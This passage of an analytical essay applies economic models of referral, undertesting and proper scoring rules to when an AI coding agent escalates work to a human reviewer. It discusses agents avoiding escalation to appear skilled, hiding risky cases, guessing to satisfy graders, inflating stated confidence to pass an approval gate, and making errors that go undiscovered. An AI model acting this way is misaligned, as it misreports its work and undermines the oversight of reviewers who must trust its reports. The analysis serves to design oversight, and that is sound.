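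This example uses their formulas. Suppose 40% of patients like this one are ill. A missed illness leaves the patient 20 units worse off than catching it would, a needless treatment leaves the patient 10 units worse off, and the test leaves the patient 1 unit worse off. An able doctor's hunch is right 90% of the time and a less able doctor's 70%. Relying on the hunch leaves the able doctor's patient about 1.4 units worse off on average, so skipping the test is about 0.4 units worse for the patient than testing. For the less able doctor's patient, skipping is about 3 units worse. Suppose also that the doctor weighs reputation and the patient's welfare equally, and that skipping the test adds 1 unit of reputation. The able doctor skips the test because the gain in reputation exceeds the patient's loss of 0.4. The less able doctor tests because the patient's loss of 3 would exceed the gain in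 reputation.

The pattern holds only when reputation has an intermediate value. If it were worth 0.2, the able doctor would also test. If it were worth 4, the less able doctor would also skip the test, so skipping it would no longer distinguish the two. Paying doctors to test can therefore backfire. With reputation worth 4, a payment worth 1.5 to the doctor would make the less able doctor test again, and the able doctor could again stand out by skipping the test. Dai and Singh find that fear of lawsuits and greater concern for patients can backfire in the same way, because both make it harder for the less able doctor to imitate the able one.

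They also consider having doctors enter their hunch in a record they can't alter before ordering the test. Both kinds of doctor may then record a hunch and order the test, because a confirmed hunch improves their reputation. This can lead to too many tests, and the old pattern is still possible.

The model would apply to an AI agent only if several conditions held. The agent's behaviour would have to depend on an ability that observers couldn't measure. This is doubtful, since an operator can run the same agent on thousands of test cases, and agents seem to have little private information about their own ability. Someone would also have to see whether the agent ran a check, treat skipping it as a sign of skill, and reward that, for instance by sending the agent more work. The reward would have to be strong enough to make a capable agent skip useful checks, but too weak to make a poor one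 do the same.

The second condition is the most plausible. Like the doctor's test, a request for human review is expensive, visible and usually more accurate than a hunch. Developers who prefer models that finish without asking for help are rewarding them for not requesting review. However, training on this preference could teach every model to ask less, whatever its ability, and models would then escalate too little without signalling anything.

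Dai and Singh also suggest a way to distinguish a concern for reputation from overconfidence. An overconfident doctor skips tests mainly when the illness seemed very likely or very unlikely before any test and the doctor's hunch points the same way, while a doctor protecting a reputation skips them in the middle range. An operator could look for the same patterns in an agent's log, although a plain penalty on tests would also reduce testing in the middle range, where the decision to test is often close.

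### Who should examine the case first

In all these examples, the agent examines the case before the reviewer does. *Using AI as Gatekeeper or Second Opinion* (Dai and Singh, 2024) compares that order with the reverse for medical diagnosis. (This is Simrita Singh; Shubhranshu Singh co-wrote the paper on undertesting.) When the AI is a gatekeeper, it sees every patient first and refers only those it considers ill to a specialist. When it gives a second opinion, the specialist sees every patient first and then consults the AI. In both arrangements, the specialist makes the final decision on the patients they see.

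If the two findings conflict, the result depends on their order. In the model, the second finding always replaces the first if it is the stronger evidence, given how common the illness is among such patients. If it is weaker, it replaces the first with a probability equal to the ratio of their strengths. Dai and Singh call this anchoring, because the first finding can remain. Even so, the rule favours the second finding, which can replace the first even when it is weaker.

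Using the AI as a gatekeeper leads to at least as many missed illnesses as using it for a second opinion, because a patient whom the AI wrongly clears never reaches the specialist. However, a second opinion leads to at least as many needless treatments as gatekeeping. Gatekeeping therefore tends to suit low-risk patients, and second opinions tend to suit high-risk ones. When a missed illness is much worse than a needless treatment, the specialist can do best without AI for some patients in between.

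In one of the paper's examples, the AI recognises 97% of ill patients and clears 62% of healthy ones, while the specialist recognises 77% and clears 95%. A missed illness costs 150 and a needless treatment 50. The model's formulas give these expected costs per patient:

| Risk of illness | Specialist alone | AI as gatekeeper | AI as second opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| 33% | 13.1 | 13.2 | 13.5 |
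| 60% | 21.7 | 23.2 | 11.5 |

The specialist does best alone only when the risk is between 31% and 35%, and then only slightly. The large gain at 60% depends on the rule for conflicting findings. When the AI finds an illness and the specialist doesn't, the patient gets treatment 91% of the time if the specialist went first, but never if the AI went first. A specialist who weighed both findings correctly would make the same decision whichever finding came first.

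The model counts only the harm from errors and ignores the effort of both examinations. This understates the case for gatekeeping, because at a risk of 10% the AI in this example would refer only 44% of patients, whereas a second opinion requires the reviewer to examine every case. A chief executive who can't read code would be unable to do that.

Dai and Singh illustrate the model with records of 210 eye patients, 47 of whom had glaucoma. They estimated each patient's risk from age, gender and a few eye measurements, then simulated the three designs. When the specialist recognised only 60% of ill patients and a missed illness cost three times as much as a needless treatment, using a highly sensitive AI for second opinions cut costs by 38% to 68% compared with no AI, and by 23% to 46% compared with gatekeeping. When the two errors were equally costly, gatekeeping did better and cut costs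 by about 25% to 45% compared with no AI. Choosing a design for each patient according to risk did better than using any one design for everyone. But the accuracy figures are assumptions drawn from a study of a different eye disease, diabetic retinopathy, so the percentages illustrate how the model behaves and don't forecast results for glaucoma clinics.

### Sending part of a case

The agent can escalate part of a case and keep the rest. For example, it could decide the technical questions about the login rewrite itself and ask the chief executive only whether a few failed logins are acceptable. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) worked out which parts to escalate when an AI has already assessed all of them with little effort.

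In the simplest version of their model, the value of asking a human about one part equals how much the human's judgement on that part varies in ways the AI's assessment doesn't predict, multiplied by how strongly this unpredicted variation affects the final outcome. Asking is therefore worth much more when the AI gives every case nearly the same score than when it always scores a part two points too high, since an operator can correct the second error by subtracting two points.

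Tan and colleagues tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. They divided a review into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and tried to predict each paper's average reviewer score on a ten-point scale. A model fitted to GPT-5-mini's assessments alone was off by about 0.70 points on average. Adding human judgements on three aspects reduced the error to 0.475, about the same as the 0.481 achieved with human judgements on all ten. The three aspects, which were the same for every paper, were originality, significance and whether the evidence supports the claims. Asking instead about the aspects where the AI and the reviewers seemed most likely to disagree gave clearly worse predictions.

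A language model extracted the human judgements in this study from existing full reviews, so no reviewer assessed only three aspects of a paper. Those same reviews also determined the scores to be predicted. When the researchers used one reviewer's judgements to predict the other reviewers' scores, three aspects still provided 89% to 95% of the improvement that all ten did. Tan and colleagues make no claim about time saved, since a reviewer has to read the paper however few questions they answer.

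The rule also never selected ethics. At most 3.8% of the reviews discussed it, so there was almost no variation to detect. The researchers recommend that organisations decide in advance which parts a human must always check. In their data, this added one question and barely affected accuracy. For an agent, those parts might include security or legal compliance.

### Choosing which reports to check

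Sometimes the operator wants to know how good a whole batch of work is, rather than what to do about one case. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies the cheapest way to find out by combining AI and human checks. The method can send an item straight to a human, have an AI check it first, or ask a human to verify the AI's report, and it stops when the evidence is strong enough.

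A human check made after an AI report adds only what the report left uncertain. In one paper's simulations, the share of items with a given property, such as a fault, was either 10% or 20%, and the AI's reports were right 80% of the time. When the AI reports a fault, the chance that the item has one is 31% if the true share is 10% and 50% if it is 20%, so a human check helps show which share is correct. When the AI reports no fault, the chances are 3% and 6%, and a check reveals much less. By the paper's measure, checking a reported fault provides five to seven times as much information as checking a report of no fault.

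Compared with using only humans or only the AI, whichever was cheaper, the combined method cost up to 36% less when the researchers varied the price of human checks and up to 39% less when they demanded greater certainty. The savings were greatest at intermediate prices. When human checks were very cheap or very expensive, the method came close to using only one source. The main analysis assumes that humans never err and that the operator already knows the AI's error rates, although an extension estimates those rates from a sample that both humans and the AI have checked.

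The escalation threshold still applies under this approach. A clean report on the login code may provide little information about the batch but still merit a review, because a fault in that code would do so much damage.

### When experts are scarce

A review also delays anyone else who is waiting for the reviewer. In *Diagnosis and Recovery in AI Workflows with Scarce Expert Capacity*, Zhou, Zhang and Peng (2026) modelled agents that share a few experts. When a test fails, the fault may lie in the requirements, the agent's code or other software it relies on. The agent can ask an expert to locate the fault, or return to a saved version and attempt a repair. A successful repair saves the expert's time, and even a failed one gives evidence about where the fault is.

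Suppose asking an expert costs 1, while a repair attempt costs 0.3 and works 60% of the time. If the agent tries the repair first and asks only if it fails, the average cost is 0.3 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7, so the agent should try. If a queue is likely to form during the attempt and raise the cost of asking to 2, trying first costs 0.3 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.1 on average, and the agent should ask while the expert is free.

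Hiring more experts can reduce the total hours they spend on diagnosis, because when the queue is short, agents can try a repair first and ask for help only if it fails. Zhou and colleagues prove that this can happen, and that easier access to experts can also justify keeping more of the existing work instead of starting again. Under other conditions, hiring more experts leads to more requests. A company that plans its staffing from past requests may misjudge its needs in either case, because those requests depended on how hard it was to get help at the time.

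The researchers also combined recorded repairs of 177 software defects with a simulated queue. Compared with fully automated repair, their method of deciding when to consult an expert raised the share of tasks finished on time by 3.27 percentage points. It raised the net value of the work by 1.85%, but this gain was uncertain because results varied between the 11 code repositories.

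## Adverse selection in referrals and the contracts that counter it

An agent can diagnose every case carefully and still escalate the wrong ones if it earns more by keeping a case than by handing it over. Human professionals face the same incentive. A lawyer who refers a client to a colleague, for example, gives up most of the fee. Garicano and Santos worked out when this incentive blocks useful referrals and which contracts reduce it. Their model is about people who trade cases for money, so it needs some adapting before it applies to an AI agent.

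### A junior lawyer with a good case

A client brings an injury claim to a junior lawyer, who studies it and learns whether it is a good case or a poor one. He can then work on it himself or refer it to a senior lawyer with more trial experience. The case brings in an income of

y = θ · e · v,

where θ is the skill of the lawyer who handles it, e is that lawyer's effort and v is the value of the case. Since the formula is a product, skill and effort both add more to a good case than to a poor one. Effort has a private cost, which is e²/2 in Garicano and Santos's worked example.

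Only the lawyer who diagnosed the case knows v, and only the lawyer who works on it knows e. If the senior lawyer reports a disappointing income, the junior can't tell whether she was lazy, and she can't prove that he sent her a poor case.

In the worked example, three cases in four are poor, with v = 1.4. A senior lawyer who doesn't take the case earns 1.15 from other work, while a junior without a case earns nothing. The senior's skill is 1. Suppose the junior's is 0.6 and a good case has v = 2.5.

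A lawyer who keeps the whole income works until more effort would cost more than it brings in, which happens at e = θv. After subtracting the cost of effort, this leaves (θv)²/2:

| | Poor case | Good case |
|---|---|---|
| Junior handles it | 0.353 | 1.125 |
| Senior handles it | 0.980 | 3.125 |

The senior earns more than the junior from both kinds of case, but taking one means giving up other work worth 1.15. A poor case isn't worth her time. A good case is, because she makes 3.125 from it, while the two lawyers would make 1.125 + 1.15 = 2.275 in total if he kept it and she did other work. The junior should therefore keep the poor cases and refer the good ones, and each good referral adds 0.85 to their joint earnings.

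### Why the direction of referral matters

Suppose the lawyers trade cases at a fixed price, which has to be the same for every case because the buyer can't check the value. This works well if the senior lawyer does the diagnosis. A junior would pay her up to 0.353 for a poor case. At that price, selling any case brings her 0.353 + 1.15 = 1.503, while working on it brings 0.98 if it is poor and 3.125 if it is good. She therefore sells only the poor cases, which is the efficient result, and the junior gets what he expects.

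If the junior does the diagnosis, the fixed price fails. He earns 1.125 by keeping a good case, so he won't sell it for less. But he earns only 0.353 by keeping a poor one, so at any price above 1.125 he will sell that too. The same problem arises with other numbers, because a lawyer earns more by keeping a more valuable case, so a price high enough to make him sell a good case will also make him sell every worse one. This does no harm when the poor cases should be referred, but it's a problem when the good ones should. George Akerlof described the same problem in 1970 for used cars, whose sellers know which ones are faulty.

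The senior lawyer won't pay 1.125 for a case of unknown value. If she must choose her effort without knowing the case's value, the average case leaves her 1.40, only about 0.25 more than her other work. If the junior truthfully tells her the value after the sale, she can adjust her effort and gain 0.37. But if she offered 0.37, she would receive only poor cases and lose 0.17 on each, even before counting the price. So they don't trade, and the junior handles the good cases himself.

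The problem also disappears if the diagnosing lawyer could earn nothing by keeping the case. A family lawyer who comes across a shipping dispute will pass it on even for no fee. Garicano and Santos note that networks of law firms in different fields or countries normally charge one another nothing for referrals.

Grassi and Ma (2016), in *Information acquisition, referral, and organization*, reach a similar result with costs in place of skill. All clients pay the same fee, and simple cases cost less to handle than complicated ones. One expert has lower costs on simple cases and the other on complicated ones. The expert who is good at simple cases wants to pass on the complicated ones, and the other accepts them. The expert who is good at complicated cases ought to pass on the simple ones, but these are the profitable ones, so the other expert doesn't trust the offer. In equilibrium, the expert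 who is good at complicated cases refers nothing and doesn't diagnose, unless the difference in costs is large. A fixed price therefore works when the diagnosing party wants to give up the cases it ought to refer, whichever party is more skilled.

### Sharing the proceeds

The junior lawyer can ask for a share of the case's income instead of a price. Passing off a poor case as a good one then pays him less, because a poor case brings in less. But the senior lawyer can also reduce the income by working less.

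If she puts in the efficient effort of 2.5, a good case brings in 6.25, while a poor one passed off as good brings in 3.5. To remove the junior's temptation, the contract must pay him no more than 0.353 when the income is 3.5, which leaves her at least 3.147. But she can also get 3.5 from a good case by putting in an effort of only 1.4, which costs her 0.98, and then blaming him. That would leave her about 2.17, so she would slack rather than work properly and clear only 1.15. She clears so little from working properly because the model assumes that competition for good cases holds her to what she could earn elsewhere.

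The contract has to set a lower target for effort. By the model's formulas, the best target is about 1.25, half the efficient level. The good case then brings in 3.12, of which the junior gets 1.19. If the income is only 1.75, as it would be from a poor case, he gets 0.353. Under these terms neither lawyer gains by cheating, and the junior earns slightly more by referring the good case than the 1.125 he would earn by keeping it. But the referral adds only 0.07 to their joint earnings, out of a possible 0.85.

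As the good cases become more valuable, the effort target has to fall further. When v is 3.5, the target is about 1.15, while the efficient effort is 3.5. When v is higher than that, the junior earns more by keeping the case and so stops referring the most valuable cases, where the senior's skill would add the most. With these numbers, a junior with at least about 63% of the senior's skill refers no cases of any value, because the gain from referring is too small to make up for the lost effort.

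Much of this depends on the assumption that the senior lawyer nets no more than 1.15. By the same formulas, if the junior could commit to paying her more for good work, she would work harder and he would keep referring even very valuable cases.

### Agreeing in advance

Two lawyers who expect to refer cases to each other can form a partnership. Before either has a case, they agree on who will handle which kind and how to divide the income. They bill clients jointly so that both can see what each case brings in.

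This makes keeping a good case much less attractive. Outside a partnership, the junior would earn 1.125 from it. Inside one, he would have to report it as poor and bring in only 0.71, the income of a poor case in his hands, or the accounts would show that he had lied. His only gain would be reaching that figure with less effort, which is worth 0.24 to him. The partnership can also promise the senior lawyer more than 1.15 for a well-handled good case, since payments made in advance can offset the extra amount. With these numbers, every case in the partnership goes to the right lawyer and gets full effort.

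Garicano and Santos prove that a partnership can always do this if the good cases are valuable enough, which is the reverse of what happens with sharing in the open market. It is harder when good and poor cases are close in value. The partnership may then ask the junior to work less on poor cases, so that he has less to gain by disguising a good one.

Under a retainer, the junior pays in advance for the right to hand over whatever case he gets at a set price. In the example, he would pay about 1.61 and later receive 1.98. The price doesn't depend on what he reports, so he has no reason to lie. The senior keeps all the income, so she works at full effort. But he hands over every case, including those that aren't worth her time.

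The table gives the expected joint earnings of the two lawyers per case, including what the senior earns elsewhere when the junior keeps it.

| Arrangement | Good cases | Poor cases | Joint earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership | Senior, full effort | Junior | 1.91 |
| Sharing | Senior, half effort | Junior | 1.71 |
| No referral | Junior | Junior | 1.70 |
| Retainer | Senior, full effort | Senior | 1.52 |

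The retainer does badly here because most cases are poor. Garicano and Santos give a second example in which the junior has 90% of the senior's skill and the good cases are only moderately better than the poor ones. In that example, a retainer is best if poor cases make up less than 48% of the total, a partnership is best between 48% and 93%, and above 93% the junior should keep every case. For an AI agent, the counterpart of a retainer is a rule that it must escalate every case of a certain type, which makes sense if most cases of that type need a reviewer.

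### Injury lawyers in New York

Injury lawyers in New York work for a share of what the client recovers, and the courts cap that share. *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City* (Helland, Klerman and colleagues, 2017) found that lawyers almost always charge the maximum, one-third of the net recovery. The client therefore pays the same with or without a referral, and the referring lawyer is paid out of the other lawyer's fee.

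*Who Benefits from the Uniformity of Contingent Fee Rates?* (Zamir, Medina and Segal, 2013) reports that the referring lawyer usually gets a third or a half of the fee. If the fee is a third of the recovery and the referring lawyer gets a third of that fee, the lawyer who does the work receives two-ninths of the recovery. An extra hour of work that adds $900 to the recovery then earns this lawyer $200 instead of $300. This is the effort problem from the model, although the figures don't show that lawyers work less on shared cases.

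However, Zamir and colleagues point out that referring lawyers know enough to notice a suspiciously low recovery and can send their next client to someone else. According to New York Legal Ethics' *Lawyer-to-Lawyer Referrals*, the state's ethics rules also let lawyers from different firms split a fee only if they divide it in proportion to the work each does or both take responsibility for the case.

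*Referral Practices Among Lawyers* (1988), by the economist Stephen Spurr, used confidential court filings to see where cases went. It compared 18 lawyers from a legal newspaper's list of leading names with 100 chosen at random. The leading lawyers got 52% of their cases from other lawyers. The average lawyer got at most 27% that way. This figure is an upper bound because the filings didn't show whether that lawyer had sent or received the case. Sharing does seem to move good cases to better lawyers, since more valuable claims tended to reach them.

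Garicano and Santos acknowledge that these data can't test the model's prediction that the most valuable cases are not referred. The amount of referral also depends on much besides how fees are divided. It fell substantially between 1972 and 1984, and Spurr (1990), in *The Impact of Advertising and Other Factors on Referral Practices*, attributes a major change in referral practices to lawyers' advertising, a growing number of lawyers, no-fault insurance and a different mix of claims.

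Zamir and colleagues report that stronger lawyers often charge nothing for referrals to weaker ones. This fits the result that a fixed price is enough in that direction, but they also give other reasons, such as claims too small to be worth splitting and the hope of a favour in return.

Law firms face the same trade-off internally. Garicano and Santos describe a common way of paying partners that bases 60% of each partner's income on work done, 30% on bringing in business and 10% on profit. If the reward for bringing in business is too low, partners hoard cases. The patent firm Watson, Leavenworth, Kelton & Taggart broke up after its partners began to suspect one another of doing so.

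### The Andersen split

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen began as an auditor and moved into consulting in 1954 because its auditors kept finding consulting work at their clients. At first the partners pooled all income and divided it equally. Auditors therefore lost nothing by referring jobs to the consultants, but the consultants kept little of the extra income they earned by working harder.

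In 1988 the partners agreed to separate the two businesses, with the more profitable one paying 15% of its income to the other. The consultants nearly always paid the auditors. This gave the consultants more reason to work, but it gave the auditors less reason to refer jobs. The auditors earned the whole fee if they kept a consulting job and 15% if they referred it. Ignoring costs, referral paid only if the consultants would earn nearly seven times as much from the job. Garicano and Santos report that the auditors began to keep such jobs, and that the consultants complained that the auditors were competing with them.

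The consultants asked for arbitration in December 1997, according to E-Commerce Times' *Arbitrator Splits Andersen Firms*, though Garicano and Santos give the year as 1998. CNNfn's *Decision splits Andersen* (2000) reports that the arbitrator let the consultants leave without paying the $14.5 billion that the auditors demanded. But the consultants got no damages and didn't recover the $1.2 billion in past payments they sought, and Arthur Andersen said the arbitrator had cleared it of breaching the contract. The story matches the model closely, but it is a single dispute between two businesses that had other reasons to part, and nobody counted the jobs that the auditors should have referred.

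### Which party is more skilled when one of them is an AI

The model ranks the two lawyers on a single scale, which is harder to do for an agent and its reviewer. The coding agent from the earlier examples knows more about the login code, but the chief executive knows more about which failures the company can tolerate. *The Turing Valley* (2024) models humans and machines who each know more about different things, where the machines pass on the problems they fail to solve.

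An agent that asks the chief executive a purely technical question is referring the case to someone with less skill. A question about the company's priorities looks more like the shipping dispute that reached a family lawyer. An agent with nothing to gain by guessing the answer would pass that question on without a reward. But an agent often can gain by guessing, since graders tend to give a lucky guess the same score as a checked answer. The temptation to guess is greatest when the agent's answer would pass the grader's test but be worse than the reviewer's.

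A moderate improvement in the agent can therefore make the overall result worse. *Strategic Referrals among Experts* (Chen, Jungbauer and Satterthwaite, 2025) models this effect among human experts who use AI. Each expert has a specialty but receives problems of all kinds. Experts earn one fee for diagnosing a problem and another for treating it. They lose the treatment fee when they refer, but their reputation, which brings in future clients, improves if the problem gets solved. AI tools that make experts better outside their specialty reduce the benefit of referring, so experts refer less.

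Their formulas can be applied to a simple example in which the two fees are equal and half of all problems fall outside an expert's specialty. A specialist solves 90% of these problems and a non-specialist 40%. Suppose that clients care about reputation just enough for experts to refer two-thirds of such problems, so that 73% of them get solved. If AI raises the non-specialists' success rate to 45%, experts refer only 30% of the problems, and the share solved falls to 58%. Once the rate passes about 48%, experts refer none. The share solved returns to 73% only when non-specialists can solve that many unaided.

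Chen and colleagues model people with reputations to protect, so these figures don't predict what an AI agent would do. But the same thing could happen with any agent that is rewarded much more for finishing cases itself than for how they eventually turn out. An operator who installs a better model could check for this by measuring results on all cases, including the ones the agent now keeps.

### What plays the part of the price

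An AI agent doesn't sell its cases. The nearest thing to a price is the reward that its training gives for escalating.

Suppose the agent earns 1 point for each change that passes the automated tests. The login rewrite has a 95% chance of passing, because the race condition appears only under heavy use. A tedious data migration has a 40% chance, although a failure would do no harm. The agent will escalate the rewrite only if the fixed reward for escalation exceeds 0.95 points, and at that reward it will escalate the migration too. The agent is in the same position as the junior lawyer, even though it may know more about code than its reviewer.

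The result changes if harm also reduces the agent's reward. Suppose acting on the rewrite causes an expected loss of $160 and acting on the migration causes an expected loss of $20. If each review costs the agent $100, it will escalate the rewrite and keep the migration. A fixed price per review now works because the agent loses most by keeping the cases that most need a reviewer. This is the earlier escalation threshold, with the agent paying for both reviews and errors.

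It works only if errors come to light in the cases the agent keeps. If the operator discovers a share d of them, the agent's average penalty for an error is d × c_w, and the threshold that maximises its reward falls to

1 − c_l / (d × c_w).

In the login example, the right threshold was 75%. If the operator discovers half of the errors, the agent does best with a threshold of 50%. If the operator discovers a quarter, the threshold is zero and the agent never escalates. The designer can correct for this by dividing the penalty by the discovery rate d, so that the penalty for a discovered error rises from $400 to $800 when half go unnoticed. But this requires a good estimate of d, which could come from thoroughly examining a random sample of kept cases. The correction also fails if the agent learns to make errors that nobody finds.

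### Whether the effort problem survives

Sharing reduces the senior lawyer's effort because she loses whatever income the junior receives. Garicano and Santos rule out a third party who could pay the two lawyers more or less than the case brings in, arguing that anyone who kept the difference would have a reason to sabotage the work.

The designer of an AI agent can fill this role. The agent's reward is only a number used in training, so crediting the agent with the outcome of a reviewed case takes nothing from the reviewer. The designer also doesn't keep any reward it withholds, so the worry about sabotage largely disappears. If the junior lawyer received credit for the joint earnings while the senior kept her whole income, he would refer a good case, because referring it would earn him 3.125 and keeping it only 2.275. He would keep a poor case, which would earn him 1.50 instead of 0.98.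 She would work at full effort, and the two would reach the efficient result without a partnership.

In Grassi and Ma's model of human experts, an organisation can make referrals efficient by charging the referring expert for the costs of the expert who receives the case. But the receiving expert then no longer bears those costs and stops trying to keep them down. A designer can penalise an AI agent for using the reviewer's time without relieving the reviewer of any costs.

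So the conflict between referring and working hard need not arise with an AI agent. But the reward must decrease as the agent uses more of the reviewer's time, or the agent will escalate everything, as the junior does under a retainer. Unlike a fixed reward for escalating, rewarding the outcome also gives the agent a reason to write a useful note for the reviewer, because a better decision raises the agent's reward.

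Human reviewers may still make too little effort for reasons unrelated to the agent's reward. If they approve nearly everything without looking, escalated cases turn out no better than the ones the agent keeps. An agent rewarded for outcomes will then learn to stop escalating, even when a careful reviewer would have prevented an error. Rewarding outcomes is also difficult when errors take a long time to appear. Failed logins show up within days, but a security hole may stay hidden until years after the training that should have penalised it.

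### An agent that only triages

Garicano and Santos mention another solution in a footnote. One worker could specialise in diagnosis and send each case either to another junior or to a senior. This worker never handles cases, so has no reason to keep the good ones. The arrangement requires paying an extra worker who produces nothing, and they conclude that the losses from bad referrals can't exceed this cost, since the parties could always hire such a worker. They add that medicine comes closest to this arrangement, but general practitioners also treat the simple cases themselves. Shumsky and Pinker (2003), in *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services*, likewise model a gatekeeper who diagnoses each problem and may also try to solve it.

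For AI, the extra worker may be cheap. The operator can have one agent diagnose each case and send it either to a second agent, which acts, or to the reviewer. The second agent may have to reread the case, which would cost about $20 at the prices of the code review service described earlier. In the login example, wrongly keeping a case with a 60% chance of success wastes $60, so the second reading pays for itself if it prevents one such mistake in every three cases. If an error costs $10,000, preventing one wrongly kept case in every 195 cases is enough.

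Chen and colleagues' model supports the same conclusion. In the model, experts refer efficiently under all conditions only if diagnosis pays well compared with treatment, and a triage-only agent earns nothing from treatment. Chen and colleagues warn that such fees would give people little reason to train as specialists. This matters less for AI agents, because developers decide what the agents learn.

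Separating the roles doesn't stop the triage agent from skipping the diagnosis, and paying it based on the consequences can distort its effort in other ways. *Health Service Gatekeepers* (2003) finds that doctors on incentive contracts investigate too little when treatment looks more expensive than it is worth. Doctors who pay for treatment out of a fixed fee investigate too much when treatment looks worthwhile, presumably because every patient they turn away saves them money.

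The two agents also need separate incentives and different models. If developers judge them together by how many tasks they complete, the triage agent has the same reason to avoid the reviewer as a single agent would. If both run on the same model, the triage agent may send the other agent the cases that both misjudge.

Diagnosis usually continues after the work begins. An agent that starts on an apparently routine change may find a race condition halfway through. It then has information that neither the triage agent nor the reviewer has, and it must choose between carrying on and handing the case back. The operator can send the case through triage again only if the acting agent reports what it found. A triage-only agent therefore suits work in which a short initial examination reveals most of the risk. For long tasks, the acting agent still needs a reward that makes stopping worthwhile.

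### Where the analogy fails

Adverse selection requires a party that can tell good cases from poor ones. The junior lawyer in the model knows the value of a case exactly, but the coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested could barely tell their successes from their failures. An agent like that can't pick out risky cases to hide. It can still favour cases with features it recognises, such as a good chance of passing the tests, and the result may look much the same to the reviewer.

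The law of agency requires human agents to tell the people they work for what they know. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) considers a similar duty reasonable for AI agents, but points out that researchers don't yet know how to establish what an agent knows or whether it reports it accurately. A partnership can punish a lawyer whose accounts show he disguised a good case, but an operator who finds an unreported fault in the login code often can't tell whether the agent concealed it or missed it.

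A lawyer reads the contract and works out what it pays, but rewards influence an AI agent mainly through training, so promising a deployed agent a share of the proceeds may change nothing. Even in training, the agent may not find the behaviour that would earn the most reward. A model of the contract describes what behaviour a reward encourages, and an operator has to test whether a particular agent behaves that way.

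Other differences work in the operator's favour. The junior lawyer can't let the senior examine a case before they agree on terms, because she might sign up the client without him. A reviewer inside a company can't steal a case from the agent, so the only obstacle to looking is the time it takes. Unlike two lawyers in an open market, the company also owns every case and can inspect the ones the agent kept, run a second agent on the same files or change the rules at will.

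Those advantages would shrink if agents from different companies traded work with one another. Each agent's owner would then have an interest in the price, and nobody could inspect both sides. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studies language models in markets where experts know more than their clients about what service they need. An agent that sold cases for a fee in such a market would be in much the same position as the junior lawyer.

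## Paying an agent to report its confidence truthfully

An operator can let ordinary software, rather than the agent, decide when to escalate. The agent states only how likely its proposal is to be right, and the software compares that figure with the escalation threshold. In the exam experiments described earlier, this improved every model's score. But the rule gives wrong decisions if the stated figures are false, so the operator needs a reward that the agent maximizes by reporting its confidence truthfully.

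A proper scoring rule rewards probability reports so that no report earns more on average than the truthful one. It is strictly proper if every other report earns less on average. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) note in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that paying an expert a flat $5 is proper, since lying earns nothing extra, but gives the expert no reason to be accurate.

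The best-known strictly proper rule is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 for weather forecasts. If the agent reports a probability r, its score is −(r − y)², where y is 1 if the proposal turns out right and 0 if it turns out wrong. When the true probability is p, the average score is

−p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r² = −(r − p)² − p(1 − p).

The agent's report affects only the term (r − p)², which is zero when r = p and positive otherwise. An agent with a 70% chance of being right scores −0.21 on average if it reports 70%, −0.25 if it reports 90% and −0.30 if it reports 100%. The squaring is needed because, if the penalty were the plain distance between r and y, the same agent would lose 0.42 on average by reporting 70% and only 0.30 by reporting 100%.

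The other term, p(1 − p), shrinks as the agent becomes surer of the outcome, so the score also gives it a reason to investigate. The diagnosis in the earlier example, which split cases at 70% into equal halves at 95% and 45%, would raise the average score from −0.21 to about −0.15. But an agent could also get a perfect score by proposing a change that is certain to fail and reporting 0%. The Brier score therefore can't be the agent's only reward. The agent also has to be rewarded for useful work, and adding that reward causes problems.

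### What an approval gate adds

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) combines the Brier score with an approval gate, which lets the agent act alone only if its reported confidence is at least r_min. The agent earns a task reward R when the gate lets it act. The weight w_C sets how much accurate reporting matters to the agent, and w_A sets how much acting alone matters.

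Take a case where the true confidence p is below the gate. If the agent reports p, it loses nothing on accuracy but can't act. The cheapest way through is to report exactly r_min, which costs w_C(r_min − p)² and brings in w_A R. The agent therefore earns more by inflating its report when

w_A R > w_C(r_min − p)².

With a true confidence of 0.7, a gate of 0.9 and both R and w_C equal to 1, the right-hand side is 0.2² = 0.04. Any autonomy weight above 0.04 is enough to make the agent overstate its confidence, even though the largest possible Brier penalty is 1. A bonus this small works because squaring shrinks the penalty for slight overstatements.

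Rearranging the condition shows that a case can be up to the square root of w_A R / w_C below the gate and still get through.

| w_A R / w_C | Lowest true confidence that passes a 90% gate |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 80% |
| 0.04 | 70% |
| 0.25 | 40% |
| 0.81 | 0% |

The Brier score still helps because it limits how much the agent inflates its reported confidence. Lovén and colleagues point out that ordinary training on human preferences contains no such term. If raters prefer confident answers, nothing in that reward limits the inflation.

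An operator who knows the weights can allow for inflated reports by raising the gate. Suppose only cases with a true confidence of at least 75% should pass, and w_A R / w_C is 0.04. A gate at 95% then passes exactly those cases. Agents between 75% and 95% all report 95%, those above 95% report truthfully, and those below 75% would lose more by inflating their report to 95% than they would gain by acting. But once the ratio exceeds 0.25² = 0.0625, the gate would have to be above 100%. The method also requires the reward for acting to be the same on every case.

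A gate could instead approve each proposal with a probability equal to the reported confidence. When w_A R / w_C is 0.04, this inflates reports by only 0.02. However, a proposal with a 30% chance of success would go ahead about a third of the time. Lovén and colleagues prove that the raised gate, where it works, does better than any linear gate of this kind.

### Helpful, calibrated and autonomous

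Lovén and colleagues prove that an agent can't be fully helpful, calibrated and autonomous at once. The agent is helpful if it always chooses the most rewarding action, calibrated if each report equals the true probability of success, and autonomous if the gate approves everything it proposes. The proof assumes a strictly proper score and some cases where the most rewarding action's true chance of success is below the gate's threshold. In those cases, a helpful and calibrated agent proposes that action and reports its true chance of success, so the gate blocks it. The model also assumes that the agent knows its own chance of success exactly and that the operator can't see it.

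Any two of the properties can hold together. Suppose the login rewrite has a 70% chance of success and the gate is at 90%. The agent can report 70% and wait for a person, or claim 90% and go ahead. It can also propose a smaller change, truthfully report 95% confidence, and go ahead, but then the company doesn't get the faster login module.

A gate is meant to stop some cases, so the impossibility result need not worry an operator. A helpful, calibrated agent that sometimes has to wait is behaving as intended. The inflation condition matters more in practice because it specifies how small the reward for acting alone must be for the agent to behave this way.

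### Finding inflated reports

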